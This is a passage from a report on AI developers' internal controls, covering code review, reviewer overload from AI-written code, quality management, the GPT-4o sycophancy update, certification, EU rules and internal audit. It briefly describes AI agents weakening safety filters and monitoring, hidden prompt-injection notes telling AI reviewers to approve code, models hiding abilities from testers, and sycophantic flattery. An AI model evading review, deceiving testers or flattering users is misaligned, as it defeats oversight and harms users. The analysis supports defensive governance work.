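Two-person approval alone might well not have prevented this failure. According to xAI, nobody evaded a rule and the faulty change was to code, so a reviewer might not have seen the instructions it would add to the prompt. A reviewer who did see them might have thought "just like a human" harmless. A better control would have been to assemble the complete prompt exactly as the model would receive it, compare it with the previous one, and test the model's replies to hostile posts. Releasing the change to 1% of replies first, while someone monitored them, would have reduced the damage further.

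Musk's comments suggest that the old instructions were not the only cause. He first said Grok had been too compliant with users. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model, as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reports. If he was right, approval of prompts and code could not have removed the fault in the model, and xAI also needed tests that could block the model's release.

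### Whether xAI kept the published prompts up to date

The published prompts did not fully match the live system. One of the passages that xAI blamed in July told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Simon Willison, a software developer, found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text had never appeared in the published history. He noted that xAI updated the public copy by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

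xAI did publish some later changes. On 15 July it announced edits to stop Grok 4 from searching the web for its own surname, which had turned up the "MechaHitler" meme, and from looking up Musk's opinions when users asked for its own. Willison (2025) links to the published edits.

After that the updates became rarer. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page dated the last update to the prompts to 2 September. At the end of May 2026, *grok-prompts*, on the tracking site SourcePulse, dated the latest commit to six months earlier. The public copy had probably fallen behind the live prompt, because xAI had edited the prompt repeatedly in the summer of 2025. However, a third-party tracker is a weak source, and the live prompt may not have changed in that time.

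xAI's current safety framework (xAI, 2026) lists system prompts among its safeguards against misuse, as high-priority instructions that enforce the model's basic refusal policy. The framework contains no rule on who must approve changes to these prompts and no commitment to publish the changes. xAI may have internal rules on this, but outsiders cannot check them against the framework.

### What studies of code review have found

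Most of the evidence that review prevents faults comes from ordinary software. McIntosh and colleagues (2014) measured review coverage (the share of changes that anyone reviewed) and participation (how actively reviewers took part) in three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK. According to *Code Smells Detection via Modern Code Review* (2022), they found that code with low coverage and participation had more defects after release.

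A later study, *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), used the original data and data from Google's Chrome browser, but did not reproduce the effect of review participation on defects. Adding the review measures to a statistical model barely changed the share of the variation in defects that it explained. Earlier defects, the size of the code and the number of authors were the strongest predictors.

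Review could still be useful despite this result. If reviewers concentrated on the riskiest files and brought their defects down to the average, the data would show no link between review and defects, even though review had prevented many. The data could also overstate the benefit of review, because a team that neglects review may neglect testing too, and the effects of both would be attributed to review. The 2020 study accepts earlier findings that reviewers detect defects effectively and efficiently, and disputes only whether measures of review explain how many defects remain after release.

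Reviewers' experience also seems to matter. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports fewer defects after release where reviewers had more experience and knew the project better. In one study it covers, files that later proved defective had fewer reviewers, who went through the code faster. The evidence supports review as a way to find faults, but gives no reliable figure for how much risk review removes. It probably applies better to code than to system prompts, because a reviewer can often work out what a line of code will do but can only guess how a model will respond to a sentence.

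### AI-written code and the load on reviewers

AI systems now write code faster than people can review it. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure does not measure how carefully people reviewed the code.

The most detailed evidence on review comes from another company, a mid-sized business software firm studied by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used AI coding tools and when.

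The researchers compared each developer's output before and after that person began using AI. They accounted for other influences, such as holidays and company-wide pressure, by using colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months as a comparison group. Their main analysis covered 564 developers, 113 of whom never adopted AI tools.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers cautiously estimate that AI use increased pull requests per developer by about 46%, though other methods gave smaller and less certain effects. By the end of this period, the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

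The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Those percentages understate the change because the total grew as well. Combining the study's rounded figures gives a rough count for every 100 pull requests in early 2025:

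| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | about 146 |
| None | 11 | about 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. This suggests that reviewers' attention did not keep up, although a reviewer can also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong.

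He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. These measures would miss undiscovered security holes and code that becomes harder to maintain. The changes labelled as AI-written may also tend to be safer ones.

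The study covers one company, which set no limits on spending for AI tools and had many new code repositories. Developers decided for themselves when to start using AI, so the size of AI's effect remains uncertain. The company isn't a frontier developer. A similar rise in volume would matter more at a company where one unreviewed change could disable a safety filter or expose model weights.

### When more changes arrive than people can review

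Suppose a developer's reviewers can fully review 500 changes a day, and AI tools raise the number of changes to 900 a day. If the reviewers divide their time equally, each change gets 500 ÷ 900, or about 56%, of the time a full review takes. If they keep doing full reviews, 400 changes a day go unreviewed.

To compare these options, suppose that 2% of changes are harmful and that a full review catches 60% of them. At 500 changes a day, 10 are harmful and 4 get through. At 900, 18 are harmful, and the outcome depends on what the company does:

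- It can review everything at 56% depth. If reviewers' ability to catch faults falls in proportion to their time, they catch a third of the harmful changes, and 12 get through.
- It can review 500 at random in full. These contain 10 harmful changes, of which reviewers catch 6. The remaining 4 get through along with the 8 in the unreviewed group, again making 12.
- It can choose the 500 riskiest. If these contain 15 of the 18 harmful changes, reviewers catch 9 and the other 9 get through.

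The number of changes rose by 80%, but the number of harmful changes that got through tripled under either of the first two options. The two options give the same result only because of the assumption about time. Brief reviews of everything work better if reviewers spot most faults in the first few minutes, but they catch almost nothing if reviewers need an hour just to understand a change.

Choosing by risk is better than both, provided the company can identify risky changes. It could require full human review of every change to rewards, system prompts, safety filters, access rights and monitoring, which AI agents weakened in the October 2026 cases. An insider who knows the categories may try to disguise a dangerous change as a routine one, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the changes classed as low-risk. These checks would also show the company how often its sorting is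 wrong.

Letting changes wait works only temporarily. A backlog that grows by 400 changes a day reaches 8,000 after 20 working days, which is 16 days of work for the reviewers even if nothing new arrives. The company can instead hire reviewers or limit how many changes its developers and agents may submit. A limit would sacrifice some of the speed the company bought the AI tools to gain, so managers under competitive pressure are unlikely to choose it. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for the depth of review alongside targets for output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

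### AI as the reviewer

An AI reviewer can read all 900 changes, at any hour and at the same depth, but it may not notice the faults that the author missed. If the same model wrote the code, it may repeat the misunderstanding that led to a faulty line and judge the line correct.

Evidence from scientific peer review suggests that AI reviewers tend to make the same criticisms as each other. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. The AI reviewers were still useful, since 81.8% of the points that only they raised were correct. These findings may not carry over to code, but they suggest that a second AI reviewer adds less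 than a second person would.

Shared errors could also make an AI reviewer look better in tests than it is in practice. Suppose it catches 80% of the faults that engineers plant to test it. If real faults are similar, it misses about 4 of the 18 harmful changes each day. But if half of the 18 come from an error that the writing and reviewing models share, it misses those 9 and about 2 of the others, for a total of about 11.

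Without AI review, human reviewers working at 56% depth let 12 harmful changes through. If they review what the AI passes at the same depth, and still catch a third of the remaining faults, about 7 get through. If they stop reading because the AI has already approved the change, about 11 get through, almost as many as with human review alone. Most of the benefit therefore depends on people continuing to review. At the firm in the study, human review became less common and less thorough as AI review spread.

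A developer can reduce the errors that its coding and reviewing models share by using models from different suppliers, although both may have been trained on much of the same text. It can measure how often the reviewing model misses faults by testing it on old changes that later caused incidents, especially changes written by the current coding model. Faults that engineers plant are a poorer test because they reflect what the engineers expect to go wrong.

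Deliberate attacks are harder to measure. An attacker can hide a note in the code telling the AI reviewer to approve the change, and an AI agent trying to evade review may be able to predict what a copy of itself will overlook. For routine changes, AI review is much better than none. For changes to the safety filters, the approval system itself or the protection of model weights, a developer should treat an AI reviewer's approval as an extra test result and still require two people to approve the change.

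## Agile development and quality management

Besides deciding whether to approve each change, an AI developer has to decide how often to release changes and how to stop faults from coming back after staff have fixed them. It can use agile development to manage the pace of releases and quality management to prevent repeat faults.

In agile development, a team builds software in short cycles, testing and releasing often, and uses what it learns in each cycle to plan the next. The name comes from the *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (2001), in which 17 programmers said they valued working software over comprehensive documentation, and responding to change over following a plan. They recommended delivering new versions every few weeks or months. Many teams at the time wrote the whole specification before they started programming, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed for years.

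Quality control means finding faults in a product, for example by testing whether a finished model gives dangerous advice. Quality assurance means making faults less likely, for example by checking every new set of training data before using it. A quality management system consists of the documented responsibilities, procedures and records that an organisation uses to meet its requirements and correct its faults. It specifies who tests the model, who checks the data, what happens when they find a problem, and how the company can later prove that they did the work.

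A team can release every day under a quality management system, and releasing less often does not mean that a team has one. Agile development and quality management conflict over documentation, which agile teams try to minimise and quality managers depend on. Version control eases this conflict because it produces much of the documentation automatically.

The word "quality" also has more than one meaning. In ISO 9001, the quality management standard for any industry, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft European standard for AI, defines quality more narrowly as meeting the legal requirements that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The difference matters for chatbots because an answer can please a customer and still harm them.

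### From an observed fault to a better test

Quality managers organise their work as a repeating cycle of plan, do, check and correct, which the statisticians Walter Shewhart and W. Edwards Deming made popular in manufacturing. Suppose a developer applies it to a chatbot's advice on household chemicals:

1. **Plan.** The developer decides that at most 1 in 1,000 answers on this subject may be dangerous, and writes a test of 2,000 questions in English.
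2. **Do.** Engineers train the model. It gives one dangerous answer in the test, so the company releases it.
3. **Check.** A user in Lisbon reports that the chatbot told her to mix bleach with an ammonia cleaner, which produces a poisonous gas. Staff translate the 2,000 questions into Portuguese and get 38 dangerous answers, or 1.9%.
4. **Correct.** Engineers block the subject in Portuguese the same day. They then find that nearly all the training examples with warnings about chemicals were in English, add examples in other languages, and retrain the model.

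The company has fixed the model but not the test, which would still pass the next model if it had the same fault. The company therefore adds questions in 20 languages to the test, which every release must pass. With 20 questions in Portuguese, the chance of catching a fault that appears in 1.9% of answers is 1 − 0.981²⁰, or about 32%. With 200 questions, it is about 98%.

Staff should then run the new test on the old, faulty model. If the old model passes, the new test is no better than the one it replaced.

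The European draft has similar steps for correcting a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. The provider has to contain the problem, deal with its consequences, and work out how serious and widespread it is. It then looks for the cause and for similar faults elsewhere, which in the example would mean testing every other product built on the same model. Finally, it checks whether the correction worked. Companies can easily neglect this check because the complaints have usually stopped by then.

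### What is different about machine learning

Because a trained model has no exact specification, developers state many of their requirements as examples of good and bad answers. These requirements don't cover cases the examples leave out. The developer above had no examples in Portuguese, so its requirements didn't rule out dangerous advice to Portuguese speakers, even though it never decided to allow such advice.

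Some faults also appear only in use, when millions of people ask questions that no tester thought of and hold conversations that last for months. Under the European draft, providers would monitor a system for as long as it is in use, checking for gradual shifts in its performance as well as single events.

A test becomes less useful once a developer trains on it. The model may learn the answers to those questions without improving on others like them, so its score rises while the risk stays the same. Developers can keep part of each test out of the training data, but even that part becomes less reliable if staff use it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 candidate models each answer 90% of all possible questions correctly, and the developer picks the one with the best score on a 500-question test. If the candidates' errors are independent, the winner will score about 92.5% on average,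 with the extra 2.5 points due to luck. The developer needs a fresh test to estimate the winner's true accuracy.

Sculley and colleagues at Google (2015) described many of these difficulties in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, which applied the programmers' idea of technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts create later, to machine learning. They pointed out that the learning program is a small part of a working system, and that most of the rest collects data, manages settings and serves answers. They also warned that "changing anything changes everything". In a trained model, one new source of data can change how much weight the model gives to all the others, so engineers can't improve one part and assume the rest will behave as before.

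Agile teams usually test small changes separately, which can miss problems caused by interactions between changes. Ten changes make 45 pairs and 1,023 possible combinations, and no team tests them all. But a team can at least test the combination it intends to release, as thoroughly as if it had tested none of the changes individually.

Breck and colleagues (2017), also at Google, turned such warnings into a checklist in *The ML Test Score*. It has 28 tests in four groups: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals, so a team with no points for monitoring scores zero even if it has full marks in the other three groups. The score measures whether a team runs the tests, so a team could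 score well with tests that check for the wrong things.

### Whether short cycles help or harm safety

Supporters of frequent release argue that small changes make faults easier to find and reverse. If a company releases 20 changes together and complaints rise the next day, any of the 20 could be the cause. If it releases them one at a time, engineers usually have only one change to check, and they can withdraw it without losing the other 19. Teams that release every day also practise withdrawing versions often enough to do it well.

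Surveys of ordinary software teams give some support to the idea that working faster need not lower quality. For its 2024 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report, Google's DORA research programme asked teams how often their changes caused failures in use. The fastest group reported about 5% and the slowest about 40%, but the second-fastest group reported 20%, twice the rate of the third-fastest. These figures are the teams' own estimates, and good engineers may be both faster and more careful. In both 2024 and 2025, DORA also found that greater use of AI tools was associated with less stable software.

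Opponents reply that some harms cannot be reversed. A developer can withdraw a chatbot update, but not weights it has published for anyone to download. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm. With 5 releases a year, the chance of at least one such harm is about 5%, and with 50 it is about 39%. If smaller releases carry proportionally less risk, 0.1% each, the chance with 50 releases is again about 5%. Releasing more often therefore avoids raising the yearly risk only if the risk of each release falls at least as fast as the number of releases rises.

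Some safety tests may not fit into a short development cycle because they take a fixed time. If a study of whether a model helps people make weapons takes three weeks and the cycle lasts two, the team has to shorten the study, reuse results from an earlier model, or wait. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of that model's dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation can speed up known tests, but it helps less with dangers that people discover by exploring.

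Short release cycles can also hide a slow decline in safety. Suppose a company accepts any release whose refusal rate for dangerous requests is at most half a percentage point below that of the previous release, because such small differences are usually noise. After 20 releases, the rate could have fallen from 99% to 89% even though every release passed. Developers can catch this decline by comparing each release with a fixed standard as well as with the previous release.

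The European draft offers a partial compromise through what it calls pre-determined changes. A provider can describe in advance the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass, including numerical limits. The provider can then update the system quickly within those limits. It can also assess the cumulative effect of all the planned changes, which would expose the slow decline in the example.

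### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, provides evidence for both sides. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The April update made the model markedly sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right.

Some of the results were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked for them.

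OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks:

| Check before release | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Stored test questions | Generally good | No release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model | Measures such as thumbs-up ratings did not show the flattery in enough detail |
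| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | Managers gave more weight to the users' response |
| Safety tests | OpenAI mentions no failure | They dealt mostly with malicious users |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the company's written rules for its models discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But updates did not yet have to pass a test for sycophancy. The expert testers did not name it as a problem either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

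OpenAI went ahead with the release because the test results were good, even though its testers felt vaguely uneasy. It later described this decision as "the wrong call". The decision was understandable, since managers who stop every release that makes somebody uneasy will release very little. But the unease came from people whose job was to notice what the other tests missed, so OpenAI had reason to delay for a few days and find out what was wrong.

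The training combined several changes, including newer data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Sculley and colleagues had warned about this kind of interaction ten years earlier.

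OpenAI used the thumbs-up rating both as a reward in training and as one of the measures in the trial with users. If people give higher ratings to flattery, training produces more flattery, which then shows up in the trial as an improvement. The trial was therefore probably a less independent check on training than it appeared.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first explanation of the problem, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A brief trial can measure whether people enjoy an answer, but not whether months of agreement leave them worse off.

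OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday they started to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

Supporters of short cycles can fairly point out that users had the faulty version for only about five days, and that OpenAI had a recent version to go back to. A company that updated its model once a year might have taken much longer to recover. Opponents can fairly reply that withdrawing the update did not help anyone who had already acted on its encouragement, and that five days is a long time in a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI could also have released the update more slowly. It went from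 a small trial to all users in two days, and a pause at 5% of users would have left time for complaints to arrive.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when they are hard to measure and users like the model. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates and their known limitations.

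DeepLearning.AI's article blames lapses in quality control, but OpenAI's account suggests that staff carried out the planned checks and the plan itself was flawed. In GAO's terms, that is a design deficiency. More diligent testing with the same questions would not have helped.

OpenAI does seem to have extended the correction to its tests. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on questions meant to provoke them. The company wrote and marked that test itself, but it had no such figure to report when it released a model a year earlier.

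### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risk and of effects on people, internal audits, reviews by senior managers, and correction of any failures to meet the standard. An independent body can certify an organisation after examining it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a check every year.

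The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate covers. It also selects controls from a list in the standard and justifies any it leaves out. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 for several of its services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from various developers. Anthropic announced its own in January 2025, and Microsoft obtained one for its 365 Copilot assistant the same year. A certificate for one product or office does not cover the rest of the company, so a buyer has to read the stated scope.

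A certificate covers a company's management system, not the safety of its models. The certifier may confirm that the company has a procedure for deciding which risks are acceptable and that staff follow it, but the standard sets no maximum for how much help a model may give to someone building a weapon. Two certified companies could choose very different limits, and a company could release a dangerous model while following a procedure that fully meets the standard.

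Anthropic had held its certificate for seven months when the three faults in its serving systems began in August 2025. The standard requires a company to find and correct its faults, which Anthropic did, though it took weeks. The certificate did not guarantee customers reliable answers, so the faults do not mean that the certifier made a mistake.

### Article 17 of the EU AI Act

Article 17 of the European Union's AI Act will soon require providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. High-risk systems include those that employers use to select staff and those that help run critical infrastructure.

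The provider must have documented procedures for, among other things:

- complying with the Act, including when it modifies a system
- designing, developing and testing the system
- managing data and risks
- monitoring the system after release and reporting serious incidents
- keeping records and assigning responsibility to managers and staff

Most of what a frontier developer does falls outside this article. If a small company builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model and sells it, that company is the provider and needs the quality management system. The frontier developer would need one if it sold such a tool itself. Its duties for the underlying general-purpose model come from a separate chapter of the Act, and the EU's code of practice relates to that chapter.

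Article 17 does not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates, which EU lawmakers set in July 2026. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, credit checks and law enforcement. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late, but the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards. The rules cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

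The quality management standard is the first to be completed. CEN and CENELEC opened the draft for comment in October 2025. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure they adopted, which allowed them to skip the final vote on a draft that received a positive response and leave the comments for the next edition. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks new regulation, they adopted the finished standard, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026.

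The European Commission then cited it in the EU's Official Journal, and the citation took effect on 14 October. As Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains, providers that follow the standard now have a presumption of conformity, so authorities will assume they meet Article 17 unless there is evidence to the contrary. ISO/IEC 42001 carries no such presumption. Although the two standards have a similar structure and the European draft reused parts of the ISO/IEC text, a company certified only to ISO/IEC 42001 still has to show how it meets the law.

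The presumption has limits because the October 2025 draft relied on a separate standard for managing the risks of each system, and on others for data, accuracy and cybersecurity. A provider could therefore follow the quality standard and still have a system that breaks the Act's rules on accuracy. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the new standard "changes everything", which is too strong given that other standards cover the technical requirements.

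Critics have also questioned how the standards are developed. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about the process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The request matters because a standard written largely by industry experts can, once cited, determine in practice what the law requires.

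### Evidence from quality certificates in other industries

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied how companies and their workers fared after ISO 9001 certification. They compared certified companies in California with similar uncertified companies, nearly 1,000 in all. The certified companies were much more likely to survive. Among the survivors, certified companies had faster growth in sales, employment and pay.

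The results on safety were weaker. Injury rates fell slightly at the certified companies, but the total cost of injuries did not. Certification may have prevented minor accidents but not the serious ones that account for most of the cost. Companies also chose whether to seek a certificate, and matching them on size and industry cannot rule out that better-run companies both sought certificates and had fewer accidents.

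ISO 9001 is not designed to protect workers, so a small effect on injuries is not surprising. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) used injury records from American workplaces to study OHSAS 18001, a standard for occupational health and safety. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and that certification itself reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. The comparison suggests that a management standard is most effective at reducing the harm it directly addresses. For AI, this favours management systems with measured targets for specific dangers over general commitments to quality.

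Certification can also fail completely. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse made breast implants under a quality system approved by the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. For years the company filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the certifier's inspectors. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. The certifier had mainly examined procedures and records, which did not reveal the faulty gel. A dishonest AI developer could likewise show an auditor excellent test procedures and a different model from the one it sells. The auditor could detect the substitution by comparing the hashes of the two models.

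The Californian study would be hard to repeat for ISO/IEC 42001, because there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers rather than a thousand, and the worst harms are too rare to compare between certified and uncertified companies. Researchers could more easily count how often the same kind of fault returns after a company says it has corrected it. A quality management system that works should reduce that number, whether or not the company is certified.

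## Internal audit

Schuett defines internal audit, the third line in the Three Lines Model, as an independent team that tells the board whether a company's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and effective. Internal auditors work at the company all year and can, in principle, open any file and question anyone, whereas a certifier typically checks the company once a year.

An internal audit team's work includes compliance audits, in which an auditor collects evidence of what people did, compares it with a stated rule, and reports any difference. Outside auditors can do this too. Internal auditors also ask whether the rule itself is adequate, since staff can fully comply with a rule on copying model weights that doesn't cover backups.

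Schuett uses "internal audit" only in its strict sense, though people sometimes apply the term to any check that employees make on their own company's products. The difference matters because an employee who answers to the head of research can't give the board an independent opinion of the research.

### How internal audit differs from testing, red teaming and compliance work

Suppose a developer has a filter that blocks questions about making biological weapons. Several groups may examine it, each with a different question:

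| Activity | Question about the filter | Who asks it |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | What share of 2,000 dangerous questions gets through? | Researchers or a safety team |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) | Can a determined attacker find a way past it? | Staff or hired specialists who play the attacker |
| Compliance work | Which laws and policies apply, and do staff know them? | A department that belongs to management |
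| Internal audit | Did the company do what it promised, and can the board trust the reported results? | Employees who report to the board |
| External audit | Do the company's claims hold up? | An outside body with access to non-public information |

Internal auditing overlaps with testing. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could hire a red team to attack the company's security, or test a model for deception themselves if they know how. But they would still report to the board on whether test results can be trusted. For example, a tester might report that a filter blocked 99% of dangerous questions, and an auditor would tell the board not to rely on that figure if the filter's engineers had already seen the questions.

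The compliance department is badly placed to carry out internal audits, however competent its staff are. It helps write the rules and advises managers on how to follow them, so if its advice was wrong, it would probably repeat the mistake in its audit.

### An early procedure for auditing a single product

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, set out a procedure for auditing an AI system from inside the company that builds it. Outside researchers had already exposed serious faults in released products, such as facial analysis systems that made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But they could usually examine only a product's outputs, and only after release. Raji and colleagues wanted the audit done before launch, while the company could still abandon the product, by employees with access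 to the data and the engineers.

Their procedure has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's principles apply to it.
2. Mapping: they record who built which part, interview staff, and start a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each.
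3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents on the data, the model and the design, and check the set against a list.
4. Testing: they try out the system, starting with the risks they ranked highest.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles and work out with the product team what has to change.

Two invented products show what an internal audit adds to an ordinary accuracy test. The first is a tool that screens families for child abuse. Its dangers are plain from the start, because a false alarm may separate a family and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead. The second is a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. It seems harmless, but the audit finds two problems that an accuracy test on faces like those in the training data would have missed. During mapping, the auditors realise that the booth will fail some autistic people, and people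 whose culture treats smiling in photographs differently. The documents then show that 77.8% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under.

Raji and colleagues used the company's own AI principles as the audit standard because the industry had no agreed one. That standard is the weakest part of the procedure, and they acknowledge that critics find such principles vague. An auditor can establish whether two people approved a change much more easily than whether a product respects "safety".

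The procedure is also lax about independence. It lets auditors write missing product documentation, which helps the engineers but means the auditors then have to judge their own work. The procedure also doesn't cover how a company should choose which systems to audit, which is the first decision an audit team has to make.

### Schuett's case for an audit team, and the limits he grants

Schuett considers the whole company rather than a single product, and starts from the board's lack of information. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them. They can replace those executives, who know far more than they do and may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report.

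A frontier developer's reports on dangerous abilities can mislead a board in several ways, and Schuett proposes a task for the auditors in each case:

- The company may never have tested for a particular ability. Auditors could examine how it chose its tests and find out what other developers test for.
- Results from the laboratory may not carry over to real use. Auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones and see how well they do.
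- The people who train a model often test it too, and may play down a worrying result. Auditors could sit in on the discussion and challenge the interpretation.
- A model might one day hide an ability from its testers. Auditors with enough technical skill could look for signs of this.

When Schuett wrote, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause if their safeguards were inadequate. A pause is extremely expensive, so the people who decide whether to pause have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Internal auditors could read the documents, attend the meetings and interview those involved to learn whether the company had kept its commitment or only appeared to.

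Schuett grants that internal audit causes friction and may delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its risk assessments, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He regards such a delay as good for society and perhaps for the company, since rushed releases are also expensive. Alphabet, for example, lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

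Senior managers can gain informal influence over auditors who are formally independent. The benefit of internal audit also depends on whom a company hires, and few candidates know both AI and auditing. Nobody had yet developed a method for auditing frontier AI developers, and Schuett expects any method to become outdated quickly.

The argument about information is convincing because it rests only on the modest assumption that managers sometimes slant their reports. It is less clear how much the auditors would change. Schuett's example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld important information. Schuett accepts that it is hard to tell what difference internal audit would have made in that case.

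### The design that Gomez and colleagues propose

Gomez and colleagues address the practical questions that Schuett left open: what auditors should examine, who they should be, how often they should audit and what they may access.

The recommended scope covers the model, the systems around it and the company's governance together, because an audit of any one can miss a failure in another. Governance is the cheapest to audit, since most of the evidence comes from interviews and documents, but the findings can fail to reflect the actual state of the technical systems. In 2017, attackers broke into the credit-reporting company Equifax through a known flaw that it had not patched, even though it had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents.

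The head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, proposes a plan and the board approves it. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to assign an assurance role, which may go to internal auditors or others. It also requires signatories to report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Employees know the company's systems and work within its security, but outsiders may question their independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows less about how the work is done, and the company must share sensitive material with it. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in specialists where the team lacks skills. The choice need not be final. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018 and had brought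 most of it in-house by 2024.

An AI developer could also recruit auditors from its own research teams. These auditors would need a cooling-off period before examining controls they had helped design.

What the auditors may see determines what they can conclude:

| Information | Examples | What it allows auditors to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | What the company intends |
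| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation | Whether a control is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether people carry it out |
| Technical | Logs, test results, code, weights | Whether the automated parts work |

Giving an auditor full access adds another insider who could steal the model weights. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest that generalists read policies and records on ordinary company systems, while technical auditors work in a closed environment with no outside network, no way to copy files and a log of everything they do. A company can also limit the auditors' time and number of queries, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research inspect the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. If a company refuses the access auditors need to reach a full conclusion, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they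 could not establish.

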